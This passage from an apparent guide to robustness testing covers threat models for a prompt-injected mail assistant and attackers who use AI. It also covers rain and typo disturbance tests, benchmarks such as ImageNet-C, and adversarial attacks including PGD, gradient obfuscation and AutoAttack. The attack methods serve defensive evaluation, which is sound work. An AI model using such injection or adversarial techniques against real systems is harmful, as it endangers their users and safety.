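Testers disagree about how strong an attacker they should assume. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that white-box attacks rest on very strong assumptions, but say the main reason to study them is to test a system against the worst case. They call black-box attacks the most practical, because the attacker uses only the interfaces available for normal use. Schnitzer and colleagues exclude deliberate attacks on the train's track detector, because the project's risk analysis rated the likelihood of such an attack as negligible and they doubt that this kind of testing is useful. They do require a written justification for the exclusion, approved by a team with expertise in safety, AI and railways.

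Testing against the worst attacker removes the need to forecast what attackers will do. If the tester has searched thoroughly, a pass also covers attackers who know less and have no more access or budget. But such tests take skill and computing time, and they may need access to parameters that a company renting its language model does not have. A poor result can also lead the developer to spend money on defences against an attack that nobody would attempt. Some of these defences reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs, as Tamponi and colleagues mention.

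Testing against the likely attacker is cheaper and gives a better idea of the system's current exposure, but it relies on a forecast that may prove wrong. If somebody published an easy way to fool track detectors, the likelihood of an attack on the train would no longer be negligible, and the project would have no results from testing against one. Attackers can also learn more than a black-box test assumes. MITRE ATLAS labels the technique of acquiring public AI artefacts, such as datasets and models, "Realized". Attackers can use these artefacts to build a stand-in for the target and practise on it.

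In most cases it seems sensible to assume a well-informed attacker with realistic access. Information about a system tends to leak, and one leak can help many attackers, but the system's design limits what an outsider can reach. For the mail assistant, the assumed attacker knows the defences but can only send mail. For the sign reader, the attacker knows the model and can alter a sign, but cannot change individual pixels inside the camera. Anyone able to change those pixels could probably change the displayed limit directly.

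### Attackers who use AI

Until recently, a tester could estimate an attack budget from the time a skilled person would need for the attack. Such estimates are now unreliable because attackers can hand part of the work to an AI model.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks how quickly AI models' cyber capabilities are advancing. It gives models cybersecurity tasks and measures each task's length by the time human experts need to complete it. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which AISI published in May 2026, reports the institute's February estimate that the length of tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. In November 2025, AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded both trends, though AISI could not tell whether this was the start of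 a faster trend.

The estimated doubling time of 4.7 months applies to tasks that models complete with 80% reliability, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. It also assumes a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text a model processes), though an attacker can pay for more. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, used a similar method with ten security professionals and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, as reported in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

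These figures measure general hacking ability, not skill at writing hostile emails, so they cannot be used to set the mail assistant's budget. They do indicate roughly how quickly a budget based on expert time goes out of date. The length of task that a model can complete grows almost sixfold in a year if it doubles every 4.7 months, and nearly threefold if it doubles every eight months.

Strong tools also reach ordinary attackers fairly soon. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without supervision from its developer. AISI found that open-weight models released between January and September 2025 were six to ten months behind the leading models in cyber capability. In July 2026, after testing two newer ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, AISI reported that the gap had narrowed. If a developer wants a claim to hold for a year, it would be unwise to assume that only governments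 and large criminal groups will have tools as strong as today's best by then.

AI also makes it easier to repeat an attack many times. Suppose each hostile email has a 1% chance of success, independently of the others. An attacker who writes ten emails by hand has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once. With a language model, the attacker can write 300 different emails, which raises the chance to about 95%. The tester should therefore set the budget in attempts, queries and computation instead of working hours, and give the people who play the attacker the AI tools that real attackers could use.

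### The mail assistant's claim

The threat model makes it possible to write out the second claim, again with illustrative figures:

> An outsider who knows the mail assistant's design and defences sends emails containing hidden instructions to the assistant's user. The attacker may use any publicly available AI model and test up to 500 drafts of each email on a practice copy of the assistant. With 95% confidence, at most 1 in 100 of the emails sent to the user makes the complete assistant send something the user has not authorised.

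"Unauthorised" still needs a definition. It could cover any message the user did not request, and any whose recipients or content go beyond the request. The unit is one delivered mail, so a mail that triggers three unauthorised messages counts once.

The result also depends on which hostile mails the testers choose. If nine of 100 good mails succeed, adding 900 crude ones that never work lowers the success rate from 9% to 0.9%, and the assistant appears to meet the claim. This dilution is harder if the attacker must develop every mail within the full budget. The testers should also set in advance the mix of situations, such as invoices, meeting requests and newsletters.

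The effect of a 1 in 100 rate depends on how many people use the assistant. In a company where 1,000 employees each receive five such mails a year, it would permit up to 50 successful attacks a year. The developer may need to set a lower threshold for this customer or require the user's approval before the assistant writes to a new recipient. The developer also needs a claim about ordinary tasks, for example that the assistant completes at least 85% of them with the same settings.

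### Common faults in claims

Some claims can't be tested because they have no threshold. For example, "The sign reader is robust to heavy rain" doesn't include a minimum accuracy. If the reader gets 89% of signs right in heavy rain, the developer and the customer could reasonably disagree about whether it passed.

A team that chooses the threshold after seeing the result has only described its system, not tested it. For example, it might expect 92%, measure 89% and then decide that 88% is enough. A team can also change the limits after seeing the result, which is harder to notice, for example by leaving out the wettest days because the camera "was not designed for them". To prevent this, the team should date and store the full claim before the test. It may need a pilot test to find a realistic threshold, but should then use different roads or images for the real test. If it later has a good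 reason to change the claim, it should record the reason and collect new data.

Another common fault is to test the model when the claim is about the whole system. Suppose the sign reader's model is right on 95% of stored photographs with artificial rain. This is weak evidence about the complete system, because the photographs were not taken through a wet windscreen and the wipers never hid a sign. Schnitzer and colleagues warn that thresholds for a single component can create false confidence about the whole system, and want safety, AI and domain experts to assess such evidence together.

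Testing the model alone can also make the system look less robust than it is. The mail assistant's model might follow hidden instructions in 8 of 100 hostile mails, while a check on new recipients blocks seven of the eight resulting messages. The model alone would fail the test, but the system would pass, with one unauthorised message in 100 mails, before allowing for statistical uncertainty. That result holds only while the check is switched on. If users can turn it off, the claim has to include that condition, or the tester has to repeat the test without the check.

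## Testing against noise, weather and changed conditions

A disturbance test compares how well a system performs with and without a disturbance, such as rain on the windscreen or typing errors in a request. The tester takes from the claim which disturbance matters and how strong it can get, and then has to produce it at known strengths and count the errors.

### From the claim to a result

Confiance.ai, a French research programme on trustworthy industrial AI, has developed a procedure for such tests, which Awadid and Robert describe in *Symposium on Scaling AI Assessments* (Görge, Haedecke and colleagues, 2025). The tester starts with the largest tolerable loss of performance at a given strength of disturbance, applies the disturbance to the test data and compares performance with and without it. If the loss is slightly too large, the tester can weaken the disturbance until the loss becomes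 tolerable. If it is far too large, the test ends. Awadid and Robert say the programme tried this on welding inspection and demand forecasting, among other uses, but the results are confidential, so outsiders can't judge how well it worked.

Weakening the disturbance shows how much the system can take, but it cannot rescue a failed claim, because the team fixed the claim's limits before the test. Ending the test early saves time but leaves the developer without that information. Awadid and Robert also mention the option of continuing until the disturbance is close to zero, which is usually worth the extra computing time. Their procedure has no step for subgroups, which the following version adds:

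1. Take the disturbances and their limits from the claim.
2. Divide the range into severity levels, including one beyond the claim's limit.
3. Apply each level to held-out data, which the developer used neither to train nor to tune the model.
4. Measure the fall from the baseline at each level.
5. Look for the level at which performance collapses.
6. Break the results down by subgroup, such as type of sign or language of the mail.

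Severity levels need a physical unit wherever possible. "Rain level 3" in an image-editing program doesn't correspond to a known amount of rain on the road until testers match it to measured rainfall. Testers also have to check that the disturbed input still has the same correct answer. If a typing error changes a meeting time from 15:00 to 16:00, the task itself has changed, and a mail assistant that confirms 16:00 has responded correctly to the message it received.

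### The sign reader in heavy rain

Suppose the test team drives past 1,000 signs on dry days and past the same signs again in natural rain of 10 to 50 mm an hour. For each sign, it stores one image and the limit on the display. The complete sign reader is right for 980 signs in dry weather and 930 in heavy rain (all figures are illustrative). Accuracy falls from 98.0% to 93.0%, and errors rise from 20 to 70. The accuracy in rain is above the claim's 92% threshold, but the claim must also be shown to hold with 95% confidence.

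| Rain per hour | Images | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 20 mm | 600 | 576 | 96.0% |
| 20 to 35 mm | 300 | 276 | 92.0% |
| 35 to 50 mm | 100 | 78 | 78.0% |
| All heavy rain | 1,000 | 930 | 93.0% |

Performance drops sharply above 35 mm. With only 100 images, the 95% confidence interval for that row runs from about 69% to 85%, but even its upper end is far below the scores in the other rows. The overall figure also depends on the share of test images at each intensity. If each row counted equally, the same sign reader would score 88.7% and miss the threshold, so the claim should include those shares.

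An average that includes mild rain could hide the problem. Suppose the team adds 9,000 images taken in light rain, and the sign reader gets 97.5% of them right. Overall accuracy in rain is then 97.05%, less than one point below the baseline. That is a fair estimate for someone who drives mostly in light rain, but it is almost no guide to accuracy in a cloudburst.

Examining subgroups separately can reveal a different weakness. If 150 of the 1,000 signs are electronic, the sign reader might get 141 of those right in dry weather and 120 in heavy rain, a fall of 14 percentage points. On the 850 painted signs, the fall would be only 3.4 points. The tester needs a separate baseline for each group, because the electronic signs were already harder to read in dry weather. Naming the subgroups in advance also helps, because among 20 small groups, one or two will probably look bad by chance.

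Since the team recorded every sign twice, it can also see which results changed. In *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call a change from right to wrong a harmful flip and the reverse a correction. A net loss of 50 correct results could consist of 56 harmful flips and 6 corrections. Those 56 pairs of images are the best place to start looking for the cause.

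### Three sources of test data

Testers can alter existing data with software (synthetic corruption), build the scene on a computer (simulation) or record real conditions (field recordings).

| Source | Main advantage | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic corruption | The same image with and without the disturbance, at any strength and low cost | Effects of the physical equipment, such as wipers, a wet windscreen and the camera's automatic exposure |
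| Simulation | Control over the whole scene as it changes, including dangerous situations | Anything its designers did not know about or could not model well |
| Field recordings | Real effects, including unexpected ones | Rare conditions, and exact control over severity |

Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) make a similar comparison for image classifiers in *CNS-Bench*. They point out that simulation needs a 3D model of every type of object, and that weather such as snow is very hard to render. Their benchmark instead uses an image generator that can add snow gradually, but the generator sometimes changes the object itself, so the picture no longer matches its label. Their automatic filter for such pictures judged 88% of a hand-labelled set correctly, compared with 65% for an earlier method, so some bad test images remain.

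In field recordings, rain usually comes with other changes in conditions that can also affect the results. If most of the heavy rain falls on dark November afternoons and the team recorded the baseline in June, the 5.0-point drop includes the effect of poor light. Recording the same signs at similar times of day reduces this error but does not remove it.

The claim about the sign reader covers natural rain and the complete system, so only field recordings can settle it. Synthetic rain is more useful earlier, when the developer wants to compare ten versions of the model in an afternoon.

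### ImageNet-C and its metrics

The best-known model for tests with synthetic corruption is ImageNet-C, from *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019). It starts from the validation pictures of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Hendrycks and Dietterich applied 15 corruptions to them, each at five severities, which gives 75 test conditions. The corruptions fall into four groups:

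- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich compare each model with AlexNet, an early neural network for images. For corruption c, let E(s, c) be the model's error rate at severity s, and A(s, c) AlexNet's error rate on the same images. The corruption error is:

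CE(c) = [E(1, c) + E(2, c) + E(3, c) + E(4, c) + E(5, c)] / [A(1, c) + A(2, c) + A(3, c) + A(4, c) + A(5, c)]

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average over all 15 corruptions:

mCE = [CE(1) + CE(2) + … + CE(15)] / 15

AlexNet's mCE is 100% by definition, and lower scores are better. ResNet-50, a later network, scored 76.7%, so it made roughly three-quarters as many errors as AlexNet on corrupted pictures. It also made far fewer errors on clean pictures (23.9% against 43.5%). The mCE therefore reflects both a model's general accuracy and how well it withstands corruption.

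To separate robustness from general accuracy, Hendrycks and Dietterich subtract each model's error rate on clean images from its error rates on corrupted ones before dividing one model's total by the other's. For example, an old sign reader might have a clean error rate of 10% and error rates of 12, 15, 20, 28 and 45% at five levels of fog, which add up to 120. A new one might have a clean error rate of 2% and fog error rates of 4, 8, 16, 28 and 40%, which add up to 96. The new reader looks better because its corruption error relative to the old one is 96/120, or 80%. After subtracting the clean error rate five times from each sum, the ratio is 86/70, or 123%. The new reader makes fewer errors at most levels of fog, but fog raises its error rate more. Hendrycks and Dietterich found much the same when they compared AlexNet with ResNet, where nearly all the improvement came from higher accuracy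 on clean images.

The mCE is too coarse for testing a specific product because it gives JPEG compression as much weight as fog and doesn't include rain. A tester can use the same method but should choose corruptions that fit the claim being tested. *Robustheitsanalyse für Vision-Modelle* (Hoffmann, 2025) presents Deepbench, a framework that selects corruptions by use, such as driving, medical diagnosis or satellite imaging.

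Hendrycks and Dietterich also built a companion set, ImageNet-P, of short sequences in which a picture changes slightly from frame to frame. It is used to measure how often the model's answer changes between neighbouring frames. If the sign reader's display jumps between 50 and 80, it is useless, even if most frames are right.

### What newer image benchmarks found

ImageNet-C rests on the assumption that models have never seen its corruptions in training. That was reasonable for models trained on clean ImageNet pictures, but developers now train on billions of pictures from the web, many of them blurred or heavily compressed. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, argue that a good score on ImageNet-C may therefore show only that a model has seen such images before. They designed six artificial distortions that rarely occur online, such as replacing each part of a picture with a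 small picture of similar colour. The 58 models they tested scored lower on these distortions on average, and their scores varied much more. The best models matched or beat the best of the 19 people who did the same task in a laboratory.

This criticism matters less when the claim is about a known disturbance. A developer can legitimately train the sign reader on images of rain, since the driver only cares whether it works in rain. But the tester should not use the rain software that produced the training images, because the model may have learned to handle that software's simulated rain rather than real rain.

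Dünkel and colleagues tested more than 40 classifiers on gradual changes in weather and style. For each image, they recorded the failure point, the lowest severity at which the classifier gets it wrong. The ranking of the models changed with the type and strength of the disturbance. A buyer who compares two sign readers only in light snow could therefore choose the one that does worse in heavy snow.

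In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested 11 openly available vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, under 133 conditions. On a set of questions that depend heavily on the picture, a strong reduction in brightness lowered scores by only 1.6 points on average. A mild glass blur, which a person would barely notice, lowered them by 8.1 points, and resampling or stretching the picture lowered them by up to 34. How bad an image looks to a person is therefore a poor guide to which disturbances to test. These results compare different kinds of disturbance, so they do not show that mild blur is worse than strong blur.

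Depending on the model, about 65 to 90% of the mild disturbances lowered accuracy by no more than one point, so an average over all 133 conditions would make these models look quite safe. Saxena and colleagues therefore also report the worst fall and the share of conditions in which a model loses more than a tenth of its baseline accuracy. Their resampling result also matters in practice, because software often resizes an image before the model receives it. A routine update to that software could do more damage than fog.

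A model that is more accurate on clean inputs does not necessarily lose less accuracy when those inputs are corrupted. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that accuracy and robustness were only weakly correlated in *MMRobustBench*, which applied 14 corruptions across seven sets of questions.

### Natural distribution shift

Distribution shift can occur without any visible disturbance, for example when a carmaker starts selling in a country with different signs. Testers can check for it by splitting the data by source instead of at random. They might keep all images from two countries out of the training data and test only on those. A random split would put images from every country in both the training and test data, so the test would not show how the system handles a new country.

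In 2020, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues published *WILDS*, a benchmark of shifts that occur in the wild, when most research on robustness still used artificially altered images. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions. One condition was ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs that Recht, a co-author, and others had collected by ImageNet's original method. Every standard model was less accurate on the new photographs than on the old ones, and accuracy on the old ones predicted accuracy on the new ones almost perfectly.

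That regularity makes it possible to ask whether a model does better than its baseline accuracy would suggest. Taori and colleagues call the difference effective robustness:

ρ = (accuracy under the shift) − β(baseline accuracy)

Here β is the accuracy that standard models with the same baseline typically reach under the shift, as predicted by a line fitted through their results. Taori and colleagues give the example of one model that falls from 80% to 75% and another from 90% to 76%. If the line predicts 68% for the first model and 81% for the second, the first has an effective robustness of +7 points and the second −5, even though the second is still slightly more accurate under the shift.

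Effective robustness is more useful for comparing training methods than for approving a product. The driver benefits from accuracy in the new country, whatever its cause, and the developer of a single sign reader has no set of comparable models to fit a line through. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) uses the term differently, to mean accuracy under the shift divided by baseline accuracy. The same two models would then score 94% and 84%.

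The size of the fall can mislead in the same way, since a model that already performs poorly has little room to get worse. *ControlledShifts* (2026), a benchmark for predicting the movements of road users, therefore compares a model both with a naive predictor that receives neither a map nor information about other road users and with the same model trained without the shift. A tester could similarly compare the sign reader with a program that always displays the most common speed limit on that type of road.

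Few of the methods meant to make models more robust helped against natural shifts. The main exception in the tests by Taori and colleagues was training on larger and more varied data, but the best gain on the new photographs was only about two points, and one model trained on 300 million images gained nothing. Later results for pre-trained models are broadly similar. In *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025), pre-training raised the score of a small network, ResNet-18, by 19 points on datasets with controlled shifts but by only 8 on real-world ones.

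### When synthetic results fail to predict field results

In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) directly compared synthetic and real corruptions in driving scenes. They tested models that label every pixel of a street scene, for example as road, car or pedestrian, and that had all learned from the same set of ordinary street images. They ran the models on those scenes with the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at medium severity, and on real photographs of similar scenes at night and in fog, rain and snow. They then checked whether the models that did well on one set also did well on the other.

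| Synthetic test | Real test | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 corruptions | All adverse conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable substitute overall, though not for every condition. The squares of these correlations suggest more caution. Results in synthetic snow account for about 75% of the differences between models in real snow, but results in synthetic fog account for only 12% of those in real fog. Synthetic frost predicts results in real fog better than synthetic fog does, so a corruption may not imitate the condition it is named after. The table doesn't help the sign reader's developer, because none of the 15 corruptions is rain.

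A high correlation also doesn't measure the size of the fall. If every model lost 5 points in synthetic snow and 20 in real snow, the correlation would be perfect, but the synthetic test would still be far too optimistic. A correlation of 0.867 is quite good for choosing between models, but it is not enough to show that one system stays above 92%.

Taori and colleagues found little or no transfer from synthetic to natural shifts, which seems to contradict the overall result of 0.759. This is probably partly because Taori and colleagues removed the effect of baseline accuracy, while Agnihotri and colleagues compared raw scores. Good models tend to do well on images with either kind of shift, and this alone produces a correlation. The tasks also differed, and artificial snow resembles real snow more than it resembles a new collection of photographs.

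Synthetic tests can at least show which inputs to check in the field. Wei and colleagues applied artificial corruptions to images and ranked the images by how unsure the models became. They then compared this ranking with the models' failures when a camera photographed the same images from a screen or a print. Under mild conditions, the 20% of images ranked riskiest accounted for 67% of all failures for screens and 45% for prints. In the most extreme print conditions, the ranking was hardly better than chance.

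A team that can photograph only 200 of its 1,000 signs in the rain could use this method to find failures quickly. To estimate accuracy, it would need a separate random sample, because it picked those 200 signs for being difficult.

### Typing errors, rewording and changes of format

For a language model, the equivalent of rain is ordinary variation in how people write. Testers can vary the number of typing errors per 100 words. In a hypothetical test, the mail assistant might complete 180 of its 200 ordinary tasks when the requests contain no typing errors, 178 with two errors per 100 words, 168 with ten and 122 with 25. How much the drop at 25 matters depends on how often users make that many errors, which the developer can measure in a sample of their requests. Typing errors also differ between languages and keyboards. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual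 Typographical Errors* (2025) covers testing with such errors in more than one language.

*Brittlebench* (2026) reports that changes that preserve meaning lowered scores on widely used tests by up to about 21% and accounted for up to half of all the variation in performance. The typical loss will be smaller than this maximum.

Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, studied only the effect of rewording. They had GPT-4o mini write five versions of each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions and gave them to 34 models, including GPT-4o mini itself. Scores fell significantly, but the ranking of the models stayed fairly stable. The stable ranking is only limited reassurance, because the models ranged from 87% correct to 24%, which is about what guessing among four answers would give, and models that far apart will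 keep their order under almost any disturbance.

By contrast, Mizrahi and colleagues tested 20 models on 39 tasks and found that rewording did change the models' ranking, according to the overview in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026). The results may differ because Lunardi and colleagues changed only the question and kept the instructions, the order of the answers and the format fixed.

Format can matter more than wording. Sclar and colleagues changed only details such as spacing, capital letters and separators between parts of the input, and LLaMA-2-13B's score varied by up to 76 points between formats. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that the largest difference for GPT-3.5 was 56 points, but the median over 53 tasks was only 6.4. The median better reflects what a user would notice, and both models are now old.

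Larger models are not always less sensitive to wording. *RoParQ* (2025) found that they usually answer reworded questions more consistently, although gaps remain. In the Llama-2-chat family, however, the spread in scores across wordings grew slightly from the smallest model to the largest, even though the average score rose (standard deviations of 0.133 and 0.156 in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*). *RoParQ* kept only questions that a model had already answered inconsistently, so its results exaggerate how common inconsistency is in ordinary use.

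Part of the apparent sensitivity may come from the test itself, a possibility that *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) raises in its title. If the correct answer is "B" and the model writes "The second option", a scoring program that accepts only the letter marks the answer wrong. The tester should therefore read a sample of the failures before attributing them to the model.

Chance is another source of error, because many language models give different answers to the same input. Suppose the tester rewords each of the mail assistant's 200 tasks in five ways, and the assistant completes 860 of the 1,000 versions. Its average has fallen from 90% to 86%, but it completes only 146 tasks (73%) in all five wordings. To see how much of this inconsistency comes from the rewording, the tester also runs each original task five times. If 162 tasks (81%) succeed every time, chance explains most of the inconsistency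 and the rewording explains the remaining eight percentage points.

### Sensor faults and missing inputs

Testers can also imitate equipment faults with AIMOS, a tool from the Confiance.ai programme. It simulates lost pixels, lines and columns from a faulty camera sensor, electrical noise, blur from vibration and changes of focus. As with rain, testers can increase these faults step by step. For the sign reader, the position of a fault matters as well as its size. Ten dead columns across the sign could make it read an 80 as a 30, while the same ten at the edge of the image may have no effect.

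The complete loss of an input needs its own claim, because a blank display is the right response to a dead camera but counts as an error in the heavy-rain claim. A frozen camera is harder to detect than a dead one because it keeps sending a sharp picture of the last sign, which the model continues to read correctly even after the car has entered a zone with a lower limit. The tester should therefore try black, frozen and delayed images, and count how often the system detects the fault within a set time.

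Models that can answer without their input are a particular risk, because a user would see a fluent answer and might not realise that, for example, a picture never arrived. Saxena and colleagues tested models with the pictures removed from the questions. Qwen3-VL-30B still got about 43% right on the questions that depend heavily on the picture, compared with 91% when the picture was included. On a harder set with ten possible answers per question, a smaller model scored 31.5% with the picture and about 24% without it, more than twice what guessing would give.

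Saxena and colleagues measure other disturbances against the difference between the two scores. Seeing the picture raises Qwen3-VL-30B's score by about 48 points, and the worst of the 133 conditions lowered it by 29, or roughly 60% of that gain. On the harder set, the same calculation is unstable for models that gain only seven points from the picture, because a few more or fewer correct answers change the result a great deal.

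Testers should run the same kind of test on the mail assistant, using missing attachments, empty messages and threads that break off in the middle. If a user asks for a summary of an attached contract and the attachment is missing, the assistant should say so. An assistant that invents a plausible summary has failed, but a scoring program that only checks whether it produced a summary will count this as a success.

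## Searching for inputs that fool the model

A deliberate change, unlike rain or typing errors, targets the model's weaknesses, so a tester has to search for the most damaging change. Researchers have developed this kind of search furthest for image classifiers such as the sign reader's model.

### Why small changes add up

The simplest classifier computes a linear score by multiplying each input value by a weight and adding up the results. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 input values, three per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose every weight is either 0.01 or -0.01, and the classifier outputs "80" if the score is above zero and "50" if it is below.

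An attacker who knows the weights raises each input with a positive weight by 8/255 and lowers each of the others by the same amount. This is eight steps on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, which a person would hardly notice. Each change moves the score by only about 0.0003, but they all push it in the same direction:

3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96

A picture of a 50 sign that scored −0.5 now scores about +0.46, and the classifier labels it "80". If the attacker had raised or lowered each value at random, most of the changes would have cancelled out and the score would typically have moved by about 0.017. A model can therefore pass a noise test and still fail against a deliberate change of the same size.

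Goodfellow and others showed that changes of this kind are enough to fool neural networks, even though the networks are not linear. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reviews this work together with later research on testing.

### Projected gradient descent

The usual search method is projected gradient descent (PGD). Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, give the rule for one step, which for the most common type of limit is:

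x(i+1) = Proj[x(i) + α · sign(∇L(x(i), y))]

Here x(i) is the image after i steps, y is the correct answer and α is the step size. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The gradient ∇L shows, for each input value, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss. The search works as follows:

1. Start from a random point within the permitted distance of the original image.
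2. Compute the gradient of the loss.
3. Move every input value by α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project the result (Proj), which means pulling back any value that has gone beyond the limit.
5. Repeat, often hundreds of times, and check whether the model's answer is now wrong.

With a limit of 8/255, a brightness value that starts at 100 may end anywhere from 92 to 108. If a step takes it to 109, the projection returns it to 108.

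This limit is called L-infinity, and it caps the change to any single value. An L2 limit caps the overall length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Under an L2 limit of 0.5, an attacker can change all 3,072 values by about 2.3 brightness steps each, or change a single value by half the brightness range. An L-infinity limit of 8/255 forbids the second attack but allows an L2 length of up to about 1.74. A robustness figure therefore means little without both the type and the size of the limit.

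An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack needs a particular one, such as "80" for a 50 sign. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) points out that targeted attacks are harder to carry out, so a defender who claims robustness should test against untargeted ones. The sign reader's developer could report results for both, since reading 50 as 80 is a particularly dangerous mistake.

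### Running the test

Suppose the developer tests the sign reader's model on 1,000 images and limits attacks to an L-infinity distance of 8/255 (all figures are illustrative). The model gets 980 images right before any attack. It gets 610 right under attack A and 590 under attack B, but only 540 right under both. The robust accuracy is therefore 54.0%.

An attacker needs only one method that works, so an image counts as correct only if it survives every attack. In this example, 70 images survive A but not B, and 50 survive B but not A. The tester has to store the result for each image, because the totals alone (610 images survive A and 590 survive B, out of 980 classified correctly at the start) would fit any number from 220 to 590 surviving both.

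The attack success rate depends on which images the tester counts. The attacks fool the model on 440 of the 980 images it had read correctly, or 44.9%. If the tester counts all 1,000 images, the model gets 460 wrong, or 46.0%, including the 20 it had misread before the attacks.

The 54.0% is an upper limit on these images, since another attack could lower it but never raise it. A 95% confidence interval of about 51% to 57% accounts only for the random choice of images. It does not account for attacks the tester did not think of, which only a mathematical proof could rule out.

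Several checks make the search more trustworthy. The tester should add at least one black-box attack, which queries the model without using its gradients. The tester should then add steps and random starting points until the result stops falling. Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000 steps, as needed. The tester should also raise the limit in stages, as with rain. The table compares a sound test with a faulty one.

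| Largest change per value | Correct in a sound test | Correct in a faulty test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 980 | 980 |
| 4/255 | 790 | 905 |
| 8/255 | 540 | 880 |
| 16/255 | 130 | 872 |
| No limit | 0 | 865 |

Without a limit, an attacker can replace the picture of a 50 sign with a picture of an 80 sign, so no model can get any images right. The model still gets 865 right in the last column, which means the attack isn't working. So the 880 correct answers at 8/255 aren't evidence of robustness either.

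### How defences hid their gradients

The defence often causes a faulty test like this. Suppose a developer adds a filter that rounds every brightness value to the nearest multiple of 32. Most small changes then disappear in the rounding, and the gradient is zero almost everywhere, so PGD has no direction to follow. Images that fool the model still exist, because a small change can push a value across a rounding boundary.

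Athalye and colleagues call such gradients obfuscated and describe three ways in which they arise:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, for example because of rounding. The remedy is to run the real defence forwards but replace the awkward step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient.
- Stochastic gradients come from defences that change the image or the network at random. The tester averages the gradient over many random draws.
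- Exploding or vanishing gradients come from very long computations, such as a defence that passes the image through a network many times. The tester rewrites the problem so that the gradient no longer has to pass through the whole chain.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that were claimed to withstand attackers with full knowledge of the model. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The researchers' new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly, within the limits set in each defence's paper. Adversarial training, one of the other two defences, adds attacked images to the training process. It kept 47% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes.

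Combining defences that were weak on their own did not help either. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) reports that attacks designed for such combinations defeated them with little distortion to the input.

### Why adaptive tests also failed

After 2018, researchers routinely tested new defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed by people who know how the defence works. Tramèr and colleagues estimated that almost no defences were tested this way in 2017, a third were in 2018, and nearly all were by 2020. They then selected thirteen recent defences from leading conferences and attacked them, reducing the accuracy of every one substantially below what had been claimed.

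Most of the original tests included adaptive attacks, but many reused an attack that had worked against an earlier defence. Others searched for inputs that maximised a loss, but the loss was a poor measure of success, so the model could still give the right answer even when the search worked perfectly. A tester can spot this by checking whether the images with the highest loss are also the ones the model gets wrong.

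The successful attacks were simpler than the failed ones. Tramèr and colleagues began with something close to plain PGD on the whole defence and added complexity only when that failed. They also looked for the one or two components that a complicated defence depended on. When the gradient was hard to use, a black-box attack sometimes worked better.

One of the thirteen defences, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Small changes to the image then cause abrupt jumps inside the network and destroy the useful gradient information. On the public leaderboard RobustBench, one model with this defence scores 18.50% under the standard attack, but only 7.40% after 30 restarts of a black-box method. RobustBench also cites an adaptive test in which a different model with the same defence scored 0.16%.

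Tramèr and colleagues say that these results do not prove the ideas behind the thirteen defences worthless. The defences might add some robustness, but their developers had not shown that they do.

### Signs of a faulty test

Athalye and colleagues list five results that should make a tester suspicious:

- An attack with a single step does better than one with many steps. The longer search has probably got stuck.
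- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack, even though the white-box attacker has more information.
- Random changes fool the model on images where the gradient attack fails.
- A larger limit does not produce more successes.
- An attack without any limit fails on some images.

The checklist of five signs that a defence hides its gradients came with a warning that it might not cover every case. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) reports that researchers nevertheless began to treat passing it as sufficient proof that a defence was sound. The paper found that some defences hide their gradients without showing all the usual signs. A tester who sees one of the five signs should repair the attack and start again, but a defence that shows none of them may still be hiding its gradients.

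### AutoAttack

Many early measurements of robust accuracy were too high because researchers had tuned their attacks badly. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, avoids most of this tuning by running four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different losses. The third looks for the smallest change that alters the answer, and the fourth is a black-box attack that changes square patches at random. When Croce and Hein retested more than 50 defended models, they found lower robust accuracy than originally reported for all but one, often by more than ten percentage points, as Talluri reports.

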